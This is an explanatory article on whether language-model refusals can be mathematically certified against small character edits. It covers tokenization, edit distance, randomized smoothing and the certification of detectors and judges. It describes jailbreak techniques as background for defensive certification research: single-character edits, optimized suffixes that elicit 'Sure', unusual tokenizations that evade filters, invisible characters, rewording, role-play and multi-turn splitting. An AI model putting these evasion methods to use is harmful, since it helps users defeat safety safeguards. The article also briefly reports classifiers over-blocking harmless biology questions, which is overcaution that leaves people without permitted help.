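# Can a Language Model's Refusals Be Certified Against Small Character Edits?

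## Background: refusals, character edits and certificates

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers of public chat models train them to decline certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Here, a *refusal* means a model declining to carry out a harmful request. Refusal is learned and can be brittle, and a model that refuses a request may comply after someone changes a few characters in it. A *certificate* is a mathematical proof that no change up to a stated size can make the model comply. Researchers first developed certificates for image classifiers, then for classifiers of text and computer files. Since 2023, several groups have tried to extend them to the refusals of generative models.

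Models decline harmful requests, but also questions whose answers they do not know. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two behaviours on 213 matched sets of four prompts in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They found that both begin from a shared internal mechanism and that the differences emerge mainly in the upper layers of the network. Certificates for refusal cover only refusals of harmful requests.

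### Where a refusal comes from

After its first round of training, on a vast body of text, a language model will continue almost any prompt. It learns to refuse in a later stage, when developers reward the responses they want and penalise others. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes how the company used to train the models behind ChatGPT either to comply fully with a prompt or to refuse. With GPT-5, in 2025, OpenAI shifted the focus of this training from the prompt to the safety of the answer. Training now reduces the reward for a response that breaks the safety policy, by more for a more serious breach, and rewards safe responses for being helpful. When a user requested the electrical details of igniting a firework charge, GPT-5 withheld the figures but offered to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier. One reason for the change, according to Yuan, Sriskandarajah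 and colleagues (2025) in the paper behind it, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, is that a trained refusal boundary is brittle when the user's intent is unclear. It is harder to state what a proof should show about this new kind of answer, because it is neither a plain refusal nor plain compliance.

Other refusals come from outside the model. Anthropic surrounds its Claude Fable 5 model with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect a request for a restricted biology task or a harmful output. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when a classifier flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable model. Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to catch some requests that are very likely harmless. At launch they blocked almost all biology questions, but an update in August 2026 cut these interventions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.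 Some systems combine the two approaches. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that screens each exchange with a probe, a small classifier that works on the main model's internal activations. The system passes suspicious exchanges to an external classifier and bases its final decision on the average of the two scores.

### Why spelling matters

Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into *tokens* from a fixed vocabulary and converts each token to a number. Many tokens are *subwords*, or pieces of words. A common word usually has its own token, while a rare or misspelled word is split into several. One wrong letter can therefore replace a familiar token with two or three that seldom occurred together in training. A human reader sees "expkains" as a typo for "explains", but the model receives a different sequence of numbers.

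Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, measured how much character edits reduce accuracy on ordinary reasoning tasks. They mistyped one character in every tenth word. GPT-5.4's average accuracy over four benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5%, and with extended reasoning switched on it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Filler words such as "um", which lengthen a prompt but leave its other tokens intact, made almost no difference to the open models in the study. Zhu and colleagues conclude that typos reduce accuracy by fragmenting tokens, not by lengthening the prompt. The evidence for this is good but not fully consistent. In one controlled test, swapping letters fragmented prompts as much as mistyping them did, but reduced accuracy much less.

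Large models can still understand text that has been split into single characters. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, gave models school mathematics problems with every character as a separate token. Qwen3-32B solved 93.0% of them, compared with 95.6% with normal tokens, though the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B dropped from 58.9% to 24.0%. This ability is a problem for refusals because a character edit can stop a model from refusing a request it was trained to refuse, while leaving the request understandable. Edits that leave the model unable to interpret the request do little harm.

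In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) found that adding one character made most of the open models they tested produce harmful answers, and they saw the same behaviour in Claude and GPT-3.5. These models are old by now, as Lin and colleagues posted a first version of the paper, covering eight open models, in July 2024.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the single-character test on models released in 2026, so the closest recent evidence comes from different tests. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) took prompts that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had refused and reworded each one 25 times. The models refused about 95% of the rewordings, but 31.8% of the original prompts for GPT-4.1 and 27.7% for GPT-4o had at least one rewording that the model complied with, in part or in full. The rewordings changed whole phrases, and some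 made the request milder, so it may have been reasonable for the models to answer some of them. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a classifier for screening requests, includes a test closer to the single-character one. In this test, run by its developers, the classifier missed 13.6% of harmful requests after letters were randomly switched between upper and lower case. Each switch is a character edit, but the test makes many at once. These results give good reason to expect that small edits still undo some refusals, but they don't show how often a single edit does.

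### Counting edits

A *character edit* is the substitution, insertion or deletion of one character. The *Levenshtein distance* between two strings is the smallest number of character edits that turns one into the other. One insertion turns "plant" into "planet" and one substitution turns it into "slant", so each is at distance 1 from "plant". They are at distance 2 from each other. Swapping two neighbouring letters, as in "meltde" for "melted", also counts as 2 edits, although it can be a single typing mistake.

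We can compute the distance by comparing the two strings from the left. If their first characters match, dropping both leaves the distance unchanged. If they differ, the distance is 1 plus the smallest distance that remains after dropping the first character of one string, of the other, or of both. Dropping both counts as a substitution. Once one string is empty, the distance is the length of the other.

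Edit distance does not measure difference in meaning. "Legal" and "illegal" are opposites but are two edits apart, and a faithful paraphrase of a sentence may be fifty edits from the original.

### What a certificate proves

Write *x* for an input, *f*(*x*) for the decision on it and *d* for the Levenshtein distance. The *edit set* of size *k* contains every string within *k* edits of *x*. A certificate at *x* is a proof that

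*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *k*.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition for malware detectors, where the characters are the bytes of a program file. The largest *k* for which the certificate holds at a given input is the *certified radius* of that input. The radius does not measure whether the decision is right. A detector that calls every request harmful has an unlimited certified radius, because no edit changes its decision. Researchers therefore also report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the classifier decides correctly and that have a certificate at a given radius. Including harmless requests in the test set lowers the certified accuracy of a detector that calls every request harmful, because it gets all of them wrong.

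Results vary widely with the type of input. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) certified a classifier that sorts news items by topic, with a certified accuracy of 38.80% at one edit and 13.93% at two. Huang and colleagues reached 91% at 128 edits for malware. But a program file is usually many times longer than a news item, and 128 bytes are a small part of it, so the higher figure does not mean that their method is far stronger.

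Checking every string in the edit set is possible only for the smallest sets. A 100-character request, written with the 95 printable characters of a standard English keyboard, has about 19,000 neighbours at one edit and well over 100 million within two. Huang and colleagues estimate that brute force would take more than 10³⁰⁸ queries for the radius of 128 bytes. A useful certificate has to cover all these strings with one argument.

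The definition also assumes that *f*(*x*) is a single fixed value, which is often untrue of chat models because they usually pick each token at random according to its probability. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) cites work by Larsen (2025) in which models frequently alternated between refusing and answering the same harmful prompt. A single observed refusal also doesn't show how likely a harmful answer was. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harmful requests to four open models and took the most probable token at every step. None of the models produced a harmful answer, but the total probability of harmful continuations among the likely alternatives was 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. Anyone certifying a refusal must therefore first specify which of these quantities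 has to stay the same.

### Why a failed attack is not a proof

A classifier's true robustness is the share of test inputs that it decides correctly on every string in the edit set. Usually nobody can compute this share, but attacks and certificates can bound it. An attack searches the edit set for a string that changes the decision. Finding one shows that the classifier is not robust on that input, but an attack can miss strings that work, so the share of inputs still decided correctly after an attack is an upper bound on true robustness. The share of inputs decided correctly with a certificate is a lower bound, because the proofs are cautious and some correct decisions without a certificate may also be safe.

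Suppose an attack defeats 30 of 100 refusals and a certificate proves that 45 others are robust. The true share of robust refusals is then between 45% and 70%. The remaining 25 refusals stay undecided until someone finds a better attack or a better proof.

Upper bounds on robustness can be far too high. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacked a Llama-3-8B model behind an input filter and succeeded on 88.0% of harmful prompts. When they left one flaw in the attack, a mismatch between the tokens it was tuned on and the tokens the model received, success fell to 9.3%. An evaluator using the flawed attack would have put the system's robustness at 91% instead of 12%. Published defences have also been overestimated. Huang and colleagues recall that attackers broke six of the nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference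 in 2018, months before the conference took place.

Defences that add randomness are especially hard to judge by attack. Chen and colleagues' attack reduced most of the non-randomized defences they tested to nearly 0% robustness but left randomized ones at 62% to 88%. They do not believe the higher figures, because the attacker could add 20 tokens, which they judged enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless-looking one. True robustness should therefore have been low, and the randomness probably hampered the search for a successful attack. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to cause errors, also leaves robustness uncertain, because it guarantees nothing about untested alterations.

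Random typos are an even weaker test, because they measure the average case while an attacker looks for the worst. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions on short messages, random typing errors and similar noise lowered one model's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points on average. A few chosen typos overturned confident decisions by another model. Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. *perturber* (2026) presents a tool that slightly alters test questions. Swapping easily confused words barely moved any model's overall score, but it changed around fifty of each model's answers, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

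### Certain, or 99% certain

Some certificates are deterministic. Abad Rocamora and colleagues' method computes a limit on how much any single edit can change the classifier's scores, and if the arithmetic is right, the conclusion holds without exception.

Other certificates hold only with a stated confidence. These mostly come from randomized smoothing, which decides by the base model's average answer over many randomly altered copies of the input. Huang and colleagues make each copy by deleting some elements of the input at random. The proof requires the exact share of copies that receive a given answer, but an input of *n* characters has 2ⁿ possible deletion patterns, usually too many to check. Their procedure therefore samples copies and computes a cautious lower estimate of the share. The certificate holds with probability 1 − α, where α is the chance that the sample made the estimate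 too high. If the sample leaves too much doubt, the procedure abstains and issues no certificate.

With α at 0.01, the confidence is 99%. The remaining 1% is the risk of a misleading sample, not the share of edits that get through. Unless the sample was misleading, the guarantee covers every string in the edit set, including one chosen by an attacker who knows the whole system. But among 1,000 requests certified separately at 99%, an average of up to ten certificates may be unsound, and nothing marks which ones. Drawing more copies allows a smaller α.

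Anyone who produces or judges a certificate for a refusal needs to know which edits it covers and whether it holds fixed a chat model's words or the decision of a classifier placed in front of the model. They also need to know how much computing time certification takes, how much it reduces accuracy, and how many harmless requests are refused as a result.

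## State which edits the guarantee covers

Two certificates with the same radius can cover very different strings. A radius of 3 may mean three characters, three words or three tokens, and it may or may not cover added text. Anyone writing a certificate therefore has to decide first which operations an attacker may use, which characters they may type and which parts of the prompt they can change.

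### Substitutions, insertions and deletions

Levenshtein distance allows insertions, deletions and substitutions, but some guarantees cover fewer operations. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) specifies which operations are permitted and counts the fewest needed to turn the original text into the altered text. If only deletions are permitted, the count depends on the direction. One deletion turns "planet" into "plant", but deletions can't turn "plant" back into "planet". *RS-Del*, an earlier paper by Huang and colleagues, derived separate certificates for different sets of permitted operations.

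Some text certificates allow only substitutions. Chen and colleagues, for example, count the positions at which two token sequences of equal length differ. Such a guarantee does not cover even one inserted character. Typing an *x* in front of "meet at noon" lengthens it from 12 characters to 13, and the guarantee covers only strings of 12. An attacker could restore the length by dropping the last letter, which gives "xmeet at noo", two character edits from the original. But the insertion has moved every later character one place to the right, so the two strings differ at 10 of their 12 positions, and covering the change would take a substitution radius of at least 10. Padding all inputs to a fixed length does not help, because the inserted character still shifts the text.

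The edits a guarantee covers affect the choice of method. Huang and colleagues explain in *AdaptDel* that strings within a given edit distance can differ in length, so the random alterations used in smoothing must be able to change the length too. Random deletion does this. "Planet" and "plant", for example, can both be shortened to "plat". Because shortened copies can overlap in this way, a method that only deletes characters can also certify against insertions and substitutions.

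### ASCII or Unicode

The earlier figure of about 19,000 one-edit neighbours for a 100-character request is based on the 95 printable characters of ASCII, the basic English character set. Unicode, which covers most of the world's writing systems, has more than 150,000 characters. If the attacker may use all of them, the same request has about 30 million neighbours.

Some edits in *perturber* insert invisible characters. One splits words into extra tokens without visibly changing the text, and another makes the text appear reversed in many programs. A guarantee limited to printable ASCII covers neither edit unless a filter first normalizes or removes these characters.

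A larger alphabet makes exhaustive checking slower, but it doesn't affect some other methods. The bounds in *AdaptDel* depend on the lengths of the two texts and how much they have in common, not on how many characters the attacker can choose from. With a method like this, there is little reason to limit the guarantee to ASCII characters.

### Edits anywhere, or only at the end

Many attacks leave the request as it is and append a *suffix*, a string that the attacker has optimized to prevent a refusal. The matching edit set contains the request followed by any string of up to *k* characters. A Levenshtein certificate of radius *k* covers this whole set, but a guarantee against suffixes does not cover a typo in the request itself. Levenshtein certificates for short texts have radii too small to cover the suffixes that attackers use. Chen and colleagues' attack added 20 tokens, usually several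 dozen characters, while Abad Rocamora and colleagues certified news items against one or two character edits.

Chen and colleagues also certified their own suffix setting. They hold the first 10 tokens of the request fixed, append 20 copies of a padding string and allow substitutions anywhere after the fixed tokens. They include the rest of the request because a defender cannot tell where an attacker's suffix begins. The resulting radius counts substituted tokens in this region, and they state that it does not certify the length of an arbitrary suffix. It also excludes changes to the first 10 tokens, which may well include the words that make a request harmful, since most requests in their test set are short.

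A chat model receives the user's text along with a *system prompt*, which contains the operator's instructions, and a *chat template*, the markers that separate the operator's text, the user's text and the model's replies. A certificate for the user's text assumes that both stay fixed. Chen and colleagues turn a language model into a detector by changing its system prompt, so they certify the model together with that prompt. An operator who later rewords the prompt has a new detector and needs new certificates. The assumption also fails if an attacker controls other text in the prompt, such as a web page that the system pastes in. The edit set should then include that text.

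The guarantee also requires the system to divide text into tokens in a fixed way. A string usually has many valid divisions, and the tokenizer returns one of them. "Probable" can be a single token or "prob" followed by "able". *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model usually still understood the task when given other divisions, but its answers sometimes changed. The paper cites Geh and colleagues (2025), who got prompts past safety filters by dividing them in unusual ways. Such an attack changes the model's input without changing the text, so its edit distance is zero. A character-level certificate therefore assumes that the attacker submits text and the system tokenizes it. Someone running an open model on their own computer can bypass the tokenizer and choose the tokens directly.

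### Synonym sets and embedding distances

Word-level work often measures closeness by meaning instead of spelling. In a *synonym* threat model, each word has a list of permitted replacements, and the edit set contains every sentence these replacements can produce. If each word in a ten-word sentence has four synonyms, the set contains 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) sentences, including some in which every word has changed. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which compares the effects of character, word and token changes on language models, takes its synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. Ye and colleagues (2020) developed certificates for synonym substitutions.

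A guarantee against synonym substitutions can cover a sentence fifty character edits away from the original, because replacing several words changes many characters. It doesn't cover typos, since no list of synonyms for "explains" contains "expkains", and it doesn't cover added words, dropped words or changes of word order. How closely the covered sentences keep the original meaning depends on the synonym lists, because a synonym that fits one sense of a word may be wrong for another.

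Other guarantees cover every input whose *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent tokens, lie within a set distance of the original ones. Most points within that distance correspond to no text, while a misspelled word may lie far outside it. A typo can also replace one token with two, so the old and new embeddings no longer match one to one. *AdaptDel* reports that certificates in embedding space typically fail to cover edit-distance changes of any size. In those cases, the certified radius in characters is zero, even if the radius in embedding space is large.

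### Converting between characters, words and tokens

A certificate that counts word edits can also give a character radius. Suppose that words are the pieces between spaces and that the guarantee covers adding, deleting and substituting them, as in *CERT-ED* (2024), which adapts *RS-Del*'s random deletion to language tasks. A character edit inside a word changes one word, but adding or removing a space takes two word edits. Deleting the space in "in form" gives "inform", which requires deleting one word and substituting the other. So *k* character edits amount to at most 2*k* word edits, and a word radius of *r* gives a character radius of at least *r*/2, rounded down. A word radius of 5 covers any two character edits, but a word radius of 1 is not enough to cover an edit that adds or removes a space.

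This rule holds only if the guarantee allows any string as a replacement word, because a misspelling is usually not in the dictionary. If the classifier treats punctuation marks as separate words, a comma typed into the middle of "rain" splits it into "ra", "," and "in". That takes three word edits, so the character radius falls to *r*/3. A guarantee for word substitutions alone covers *r* edits inside words but no edit that joins or splits them, so it gives no Levenshtein radius.

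A certificate can cover insertions and deletions without becoming weaker. *CERT-ED* compares its method with RanMASK, an earlier smoothing method, on word substitutions, the kind of change RanMASK certifies. On four of five datasets, the *CERT-ED* method was more accurate and certified larger sets of altered texts.

Subword tokens have no equally simple rule, because one character edit can change how the tokenizer splits a word. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "young", which is one token, and the typo "youneg", which becomes "you" and "neg". Inserting one letter therefore results in two token edits. It also changes the number of tokens, so a guarantee for token substitutions would not cover it at any radius.

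In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured this effect across five families of tokenizer. When they altered a tenth of the characters at random, each character edit changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a whole word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. On these figures, a token radius of 2 is often too small to cover even one typo. However, a certificate must cover the worst case, which these averages over random edits don't measure. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, found that those with a token for each complete word tended to be more vulnerable to typos than those that use smaller pieces.

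Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build tokens, starts from single characters or bytes and joins neighbouring pairs according to an ordered list of merge rules. One rule in GPT-2's list joins two l's. Applied to a long row of l's, it pairs them from the left, so an extra "l" at the front changes every pairing, however long the row is. In *Formalizing BPE Tokenization*, Berglund and van der Merwe (2023) found in random tests that such effects often stay within a limited distance. *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding* (Nidhögg, 2026) gives worst-case bounds and proves that GPT-2's complete list has no such limit.

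The number of tokens that change has a limit, because shifted pairs can still produce the same tokens. For a list of *m* merge rules that meets an ordering condition, as GPT-2's does, Nidhögg proves that one character edit changes at most (*m* + 1)(*m* + 2)/2 tokens. GPT-2 has 50,000 rules, so the limit is about 1.25 billion tokens. A sharper bound uses the number of rules that join two copies of the same token. GPT-2 has 244 of these, which lowers the limit to about 12.3 million tokens. This still exceeds the length of almost any prompt, so it doesn't help convert a token radius.

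Text added at the end has a much smaller effect on earlier tokens. With GPT-2's rules, no suffix can change a token that ends 129 or more bytes before the end of the original text.

In most real tokenizers, an edit can change fewer tokens than the merge rules alone would allow, because the tokenizer first cuts the text into chunks. *TokDrift* (2025) describes these as typically words, short runs of digits and runs of punctuation. The merge rules then work within each chunk, so an edit affects only the chunks it touches. If those chunks contain *L* bytes in total, they make up at most *L* tokens, or *L* + 1 after an ASCII character is inserted, so the edit can change at most *L* + 1 tokens. For a ten-letter word with the space before it, the limit is 12. But chunks have no maximum length, as Nidhögg points out, so this limit depends on the request.

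The exact figure for one edit to a particular request is easy to find by tokenizing every string one edit away from it, without running the language model. Doubling this figure does not extend the result to two edits, because the second edit starts from a different string, which may have longer chunks.

A simpler solution is to certify against character edits from the start. Chen and colleagues do this for SmoothLLM, a defence that alters random characters of a prompt. They therefore report its radius in characters and the radii of their other methods in tokens, so the two are not directly comparable.

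A guarantee stated in byte edits also has to be converted to character edits. UTF-8, the most common text encoding, uses one byte for an ASCII character and up to four for others, so inserting an emoji can take four byte edits.

| What a guarantee of radius *r* counts | Certified radius in characters |
|---|---|
| Byte edits | *r* if all text is ASCII; at least *r*/4, rounded down, for all of Unicode |
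| Word edits, with words split at spaces | at least *r*/2, rounded down |
| Word edits, with punctuation marks as words | at least *r*/3, rounded down |
| Subword token edits | depends on the tokenizer and the request |
| Substitutions only, of characters, words or tokens | 0, because an insertion can fall outside the set |
| Synonym replacements | 0 |
| Embedding distance | typically 0 |

### How well models read misspelled text

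Whether a radius of two or three edits is useful depends on how many edits a request can take before the model can no longer decode its meaning.

Some models can read text with as many edits as it has characters. Zhuo and colleagues inserted an invisible Unicode character after every character in school mathematics problems, so that "the" became six tokens. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%. With three invisible characters after each visible one, it still solved 70.6% of the problems. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one invisible character after each visible one, and to 2.2% with three. Llama models performed very poorly on the altered text.

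Hints in the prompt recovered much of the lost accuracy. With extended reasoning off, Qwen3-30B solved 43.4% of the problems that had one invisible character after each visible one. An instruction to remove the noise raised this to 66.0%, and a worked example to 78.8%. An attacker could add either hint to a prompt. The type of inserted character also matters. A visible "A" after every character reduced Qwen3-30B's accuracy to 3.2%, apparently because the tokenizer merged the added letters with their neighbours.

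Ordinary typos do less damage per edit than these results might suggest. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) imitated human typing mistakes in 12 languages and tested 18 open models of up to 13 billion parameters. With seven typos for every ten words, the Qwen models' accuracy on mathematics fell from around 40% to around 27%. One typo per ten words made almost no difference when the same models judged whether one sentence follows from another. Zhao and colleagues left the task instructions and all numbers free of typos, which made the tests easier.

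One misread word can spoil a whole solution in mathematics, and the same is true of the reasoning tasks on which Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4. Recognizing what a request is about is probably closer to the sentence task, so the mathematics and reasoning scores likely understate how well a model follows a misspelled request. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may tolerate more edits.

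Small classifiers may lose the meaning sooner than large models do. Tao and colleagues tested nine sentence-embedding models, which represent a sentence's meaning as a vector, with at most 335 million parameters each. When they replaced a tenth of the characters at random, the models kept 51% to 63% of their normal performance at judging whether two sentences mean the same. In a separate comparison of models trained identically, one that reads single characters kept 70%, while three that read subwords kept 49% to 55%. The comparison with large models is rough because they were given different tasks. Still, it suggests a weakness in systems that put a small refusal detector in front of a large model, since the detector may fail to interpret a misspelled request that the large model can. Character-level detectors therefore look like a sensible choice.

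### Requests outside every small edit set

Rewording a request takes it far beyond any radius certified for short texts. "How do I pick a lock?" has 21 characters, and "Explain how someone could open a lock without having its key." has 61. Each edit changes the length by at most one character, so turning one into the other takes at least 40 edits. Heverin reworded refused prompts in this way.

Translating the question into Russian replaces all 15 of its letters, so it takes at least 15 edits. Role-play leaves the question intact but surrounds it with a story, and adding a 300-character story takes 300 insertions. A user can also spread a request over several turns that are each harmless. A certificate for single messages doesn't help there, because the model wouldn't refuse any of them. If the certificate covers the whole conversation instead, every added turn counts as a long insertion.

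A much larger radius would not solve this. Any string of up to 40 characters is within 40 edits of the lock question, so a detector certified to refuse everything within that distance would also have to refuse harmless questions such as "What time is it?"

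## Choose which decision is certified

Certification needs a decision with only a few possible outcomes, such as a topic classifier's choice among a handful of labels. A generative model returns text, and two refusals that differ by a comma are different outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token replies. Proving that a reply stays the same word for word would be very hard, and operators don't need it because they only want the model to keep refusing, whatever the wording.

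Anyone certifying refusals has to reduce the model's behaviour to a yes-or-no question. Chen and colleagues consider whether the request is harmful, whether the reply opens with "sure", and whether the whole reply is safe. For each question, they use randomized smoothing to try to prove that the average answer stays above a threshold for every request in the edit set.

### A detector that reads the request

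A smoothed refusal detector screens each request before it reaches the model. If the detector flags the request, the system returns a fixed refusal without passing it to the model. The certificate then proves that the system would also refuse every other string in the edit set.

Certifying the detector's decision avoids most of the difficulties of generated text. The refusal has fixed wording, so nobody has to interpret it, and it doesn't matter that the model picks its tokens at random. Harmless requests that pass the detector reach the model unaltered, so smoothing doesn't make the answers worse. But the certificate covers only the detector's decision. If the system hands flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing, as Anthropic's does with some biology questions, the certificate guarantees the handover but not what the reply will contain.

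If the smoothed detector passes a harmful request, no certificate exists for that request, and only the model's own training can prevent a harmful answer. Chen and colleagues use language models as detectors and instruct them to answer "Safe" when a request is unclear, which reduces false refusals but lets some veiled requests through.

The detector and the model may also interpret the same text differently. One of the detectors classified "how to make a bomb" as safe when the words "do not answer this question" followed it. That reading is defensible, but a model that ignored those words would still give the instructions. Chen and colleagues state that their guarantees do not certify the safety of a whole deployed system.

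### A reply that does not open with "sure"

Many attacks search for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply with "Sure", because a model that begins this way usually goes on to comply. Chen and colleagues therefore consider certifying the probability that the first word is not "sure". They set the threshold at 1 − 1/*V*, where *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The most probable token must have a probability of at least 1/*V*, so "sure" can't be the most probable token if the average stays above the threshold. A smoothed model that always picks the most probable token will then not open with "sure" anywhere in the edit set.

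Such a proof rules out very little harm, because the model can still open with "Certainly", go straight to the instructions, or apologize and then comply. Chen and colleagues note that the approach fails against attackers who aim for a different opening. A reply that begins with "Sure" also isn't always harmful. In one of their examples, a step that repairs altered text changed "hack into a corporate network" to "log into a corporate network", and the model replied "Sure" and explained how to log in.

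The high threshold also makes the certificate almost impossible to obtain. Suppose smoothing masks each token with probability *β* and an attacker substitutes *d* tokens. A masked copy of the altered request can match a masked copy of the original only if the masks hide all *d* substituted tokens, which happens with probability *β*ᵈ. The proof must allow for every other copy giving the wrong answer. So even if all copies of the original give the right answer, the proof guarantees that, on average, only a fraction *β*ᵈ of the altered request's copies will.

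When *β* is 0.25 and one token is substituted, the guaranteed average is 0.25. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the threshold is about 0.99998. Smoothing would have to mask almost every token to reach that threshold, and the model could then no longer read the request.

### A judge's verdict on the whole reply

Certifying the whole reply comes closest to what an operator wants. A *judge*, usually another language model, reads the reply and labels it safe or unsafe. If the average share of safe replies stays above the threshold throughout the edit set, each reply from the smoothed system is safe with a probability of at least that threshold, provided the judge is right. The same method could certify anything a judge can check, such as whether code is correct.

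The limit of *β*ᵈ makes this guarantee weak too. With *β* at 0.25 and two substituted tokens, the guaranteed probability of a safe reply is at most 6.25%. A detector can use a guarantee this low because its threshold can be far lower. It very rarely flags copies of a harmless request, so Chen and colleagues have it refuse a request when it judges more than about one copy in 20,000 harmful. An equally low threshold for replies would only guarantee that at least one reply in 20,000 is safe, which is no protection. They therefore certify detectors, and reach an average radius of about two substituted tokens with GPT-4o. They call this a workaround and expect that stronger guarantees will need more information about the model, such as a limit on how quickly its output can change.

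A guarantee for replies also needs a high probability of safety because users can resend a request many times. If each reply is independently safe with probability 99%, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 100 attempts is 63%. If the probability is 50%, ten attempts are almost certain to produce a harmful reply. With a smoothed detector, resending a request seldom changes the decision unless the average is close to the threshold.

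The judge has to read the whole reply, since a model may refuse in its first sentence and comply in its third. Many evaluations search for stock phrases instead. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of ten fixed refusal phrases, and they note that this does not measure harm. A reply such as "I'm sorry, I can't recommend this, but the steps are as follows" could count as a refusal, and a safe, helpful reply without any of the phrases would count as a successful attack. The robustness figures of 62% to 88% for randomized defences, quoted earlier, are therefore shares of replies that contained a refusal phrase. Phrase matching would be even less reliable for newer models such as GPT-5, which often give a partial, safe answer instead of a plain refusal.

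### Errors by the judge

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, certified a judge's verdict for a model that reads an image together with a text prompt. Their attacker leaves the text alone and alters the image slightly to make the model answer a harmful request. To certify a refusal, they add random noise to many copies of the image, collect the model's reply to each, and have a second model, Gemma 2, label the replies harmful or harmless. If a share *p* of the replies is harmless, and *p* is above one half, then the majority stays harmless for every image within a distance of

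*σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where *σ* is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With *σ* at 0.5, as in their tests, and *p* at 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

The radius depends on the true share of harmless replies, but the procedure observes only the judge's labels. Let *ε* be the judge's error rate. If the judge makes errors equally often in both directions, it labels as harmless a share

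*q* = *p*(1 − *ε*) + (1 − *p*)*ε*, so that *p* = (*q* − *ε*)/(1 − 2*ε*).

If the judge labels 90% of the replies harmless and is wrong 5% of the time, the true share of harmless replies is 94.4%. The true share is at least the observed share *q* whenever *q* is above one half and the judge's error rate *ε* is below one half. An operator who ignores the judge's errors therefore gets a radius that is too small but still valid, and doesn't need to know the exact error rate.

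This result depends on the judge's errors being equally common in both directions. Suppose that 60% of the replies are harmful, and that the judge misses 20% of those but never mislabels a harmless reply. It then labels 52% of all replies harmless. The judge is wrong on only 12% of replies, but with enough samples the procedure would certify that most replies are harmless when most are harmful. Anyone who relies on a judge should therefore measure how often it misses harmful replies, separately from its overall error rate.

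A guarantee that most replies are harmless is also modest. Almost half of the possible replies to an altered image may still be harmful, and a system that picks a reply at random could send the user one of those. Seferis and colleagues acknowledge that their smoothed system returns a label, whereas the original model returns text. They also describe a version that returns text, in which a judge groups replies with the same meaning and the system returns one from the largest group.

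Certification took 38 seconds with 1,000 noisy copies on four data-centre graphics processors. With 100 copies it took 2.8 seconds and still gave about 60% of the radius. The plotted results cover four harmful prompts, one of which could not be certified because the model's replies were mostly harmful even without an attack.

None of this covers a change to the text, because the radius measures distance between images and the certificate assumes that the prompt stays exactly the same. Seferis and colleagues leave text to future work because it has no direct equivalent of the noise they add to images. Random masking could replace that noise, but the limit of *β*ᵈ would then apply.

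### The smoothed system and the original model

A certificate from smoothing holds for the smoothed system, but the original model may still change its answer after one edit. This matters little for a detector, because the system uses the smoothed detector for the decision and the original model only for the answer. A certificate for replies requires the system to answer from altered copies of the request. An operator who sends the original request to the original model instead, perhaps to get better answers, loses the guarantee.

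Answering from altered copies can make answers worse, because many models handle damaged text poorly. Chen and colleagues add a *purifier*, a model that repairs each copy before the next model reads it. The purifier may restore a word incorrectly, for example by changing "hack into" to "log into". If the system is certified for safe replies, the user then receives a safe answer to a different question. A detector that reads the repaired copy may miss a harmful request. The purifier is part of the certified system, so replacing it means certifying the system again.

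### Off-topic replies to any prompt

Other guarantees for language models don't involve edits. A health service that runs a medical chatbot may want proof that it will discuss only medicine, whatever the user types. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) calls this *domain certification* and proposes a method named VALID. The method adds a much smaller language model, the *guide*, trained only on text about the permitted subject.

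The main model drafts a reply *y* of *N* tokens to the prompt *x*. VALID then compares *L*(*y*|*x*), the probability of this reply under the main model, with *G*(*y*), the probability that the guide would produce the same text without seeing the prompt. The system sends the reply only if

*L*(*y*|*x*) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ*G*(*y*),

where *k* controls how strict the test is. Otherwise the main model tries again, up to *T* times, after which the system declines to answer.

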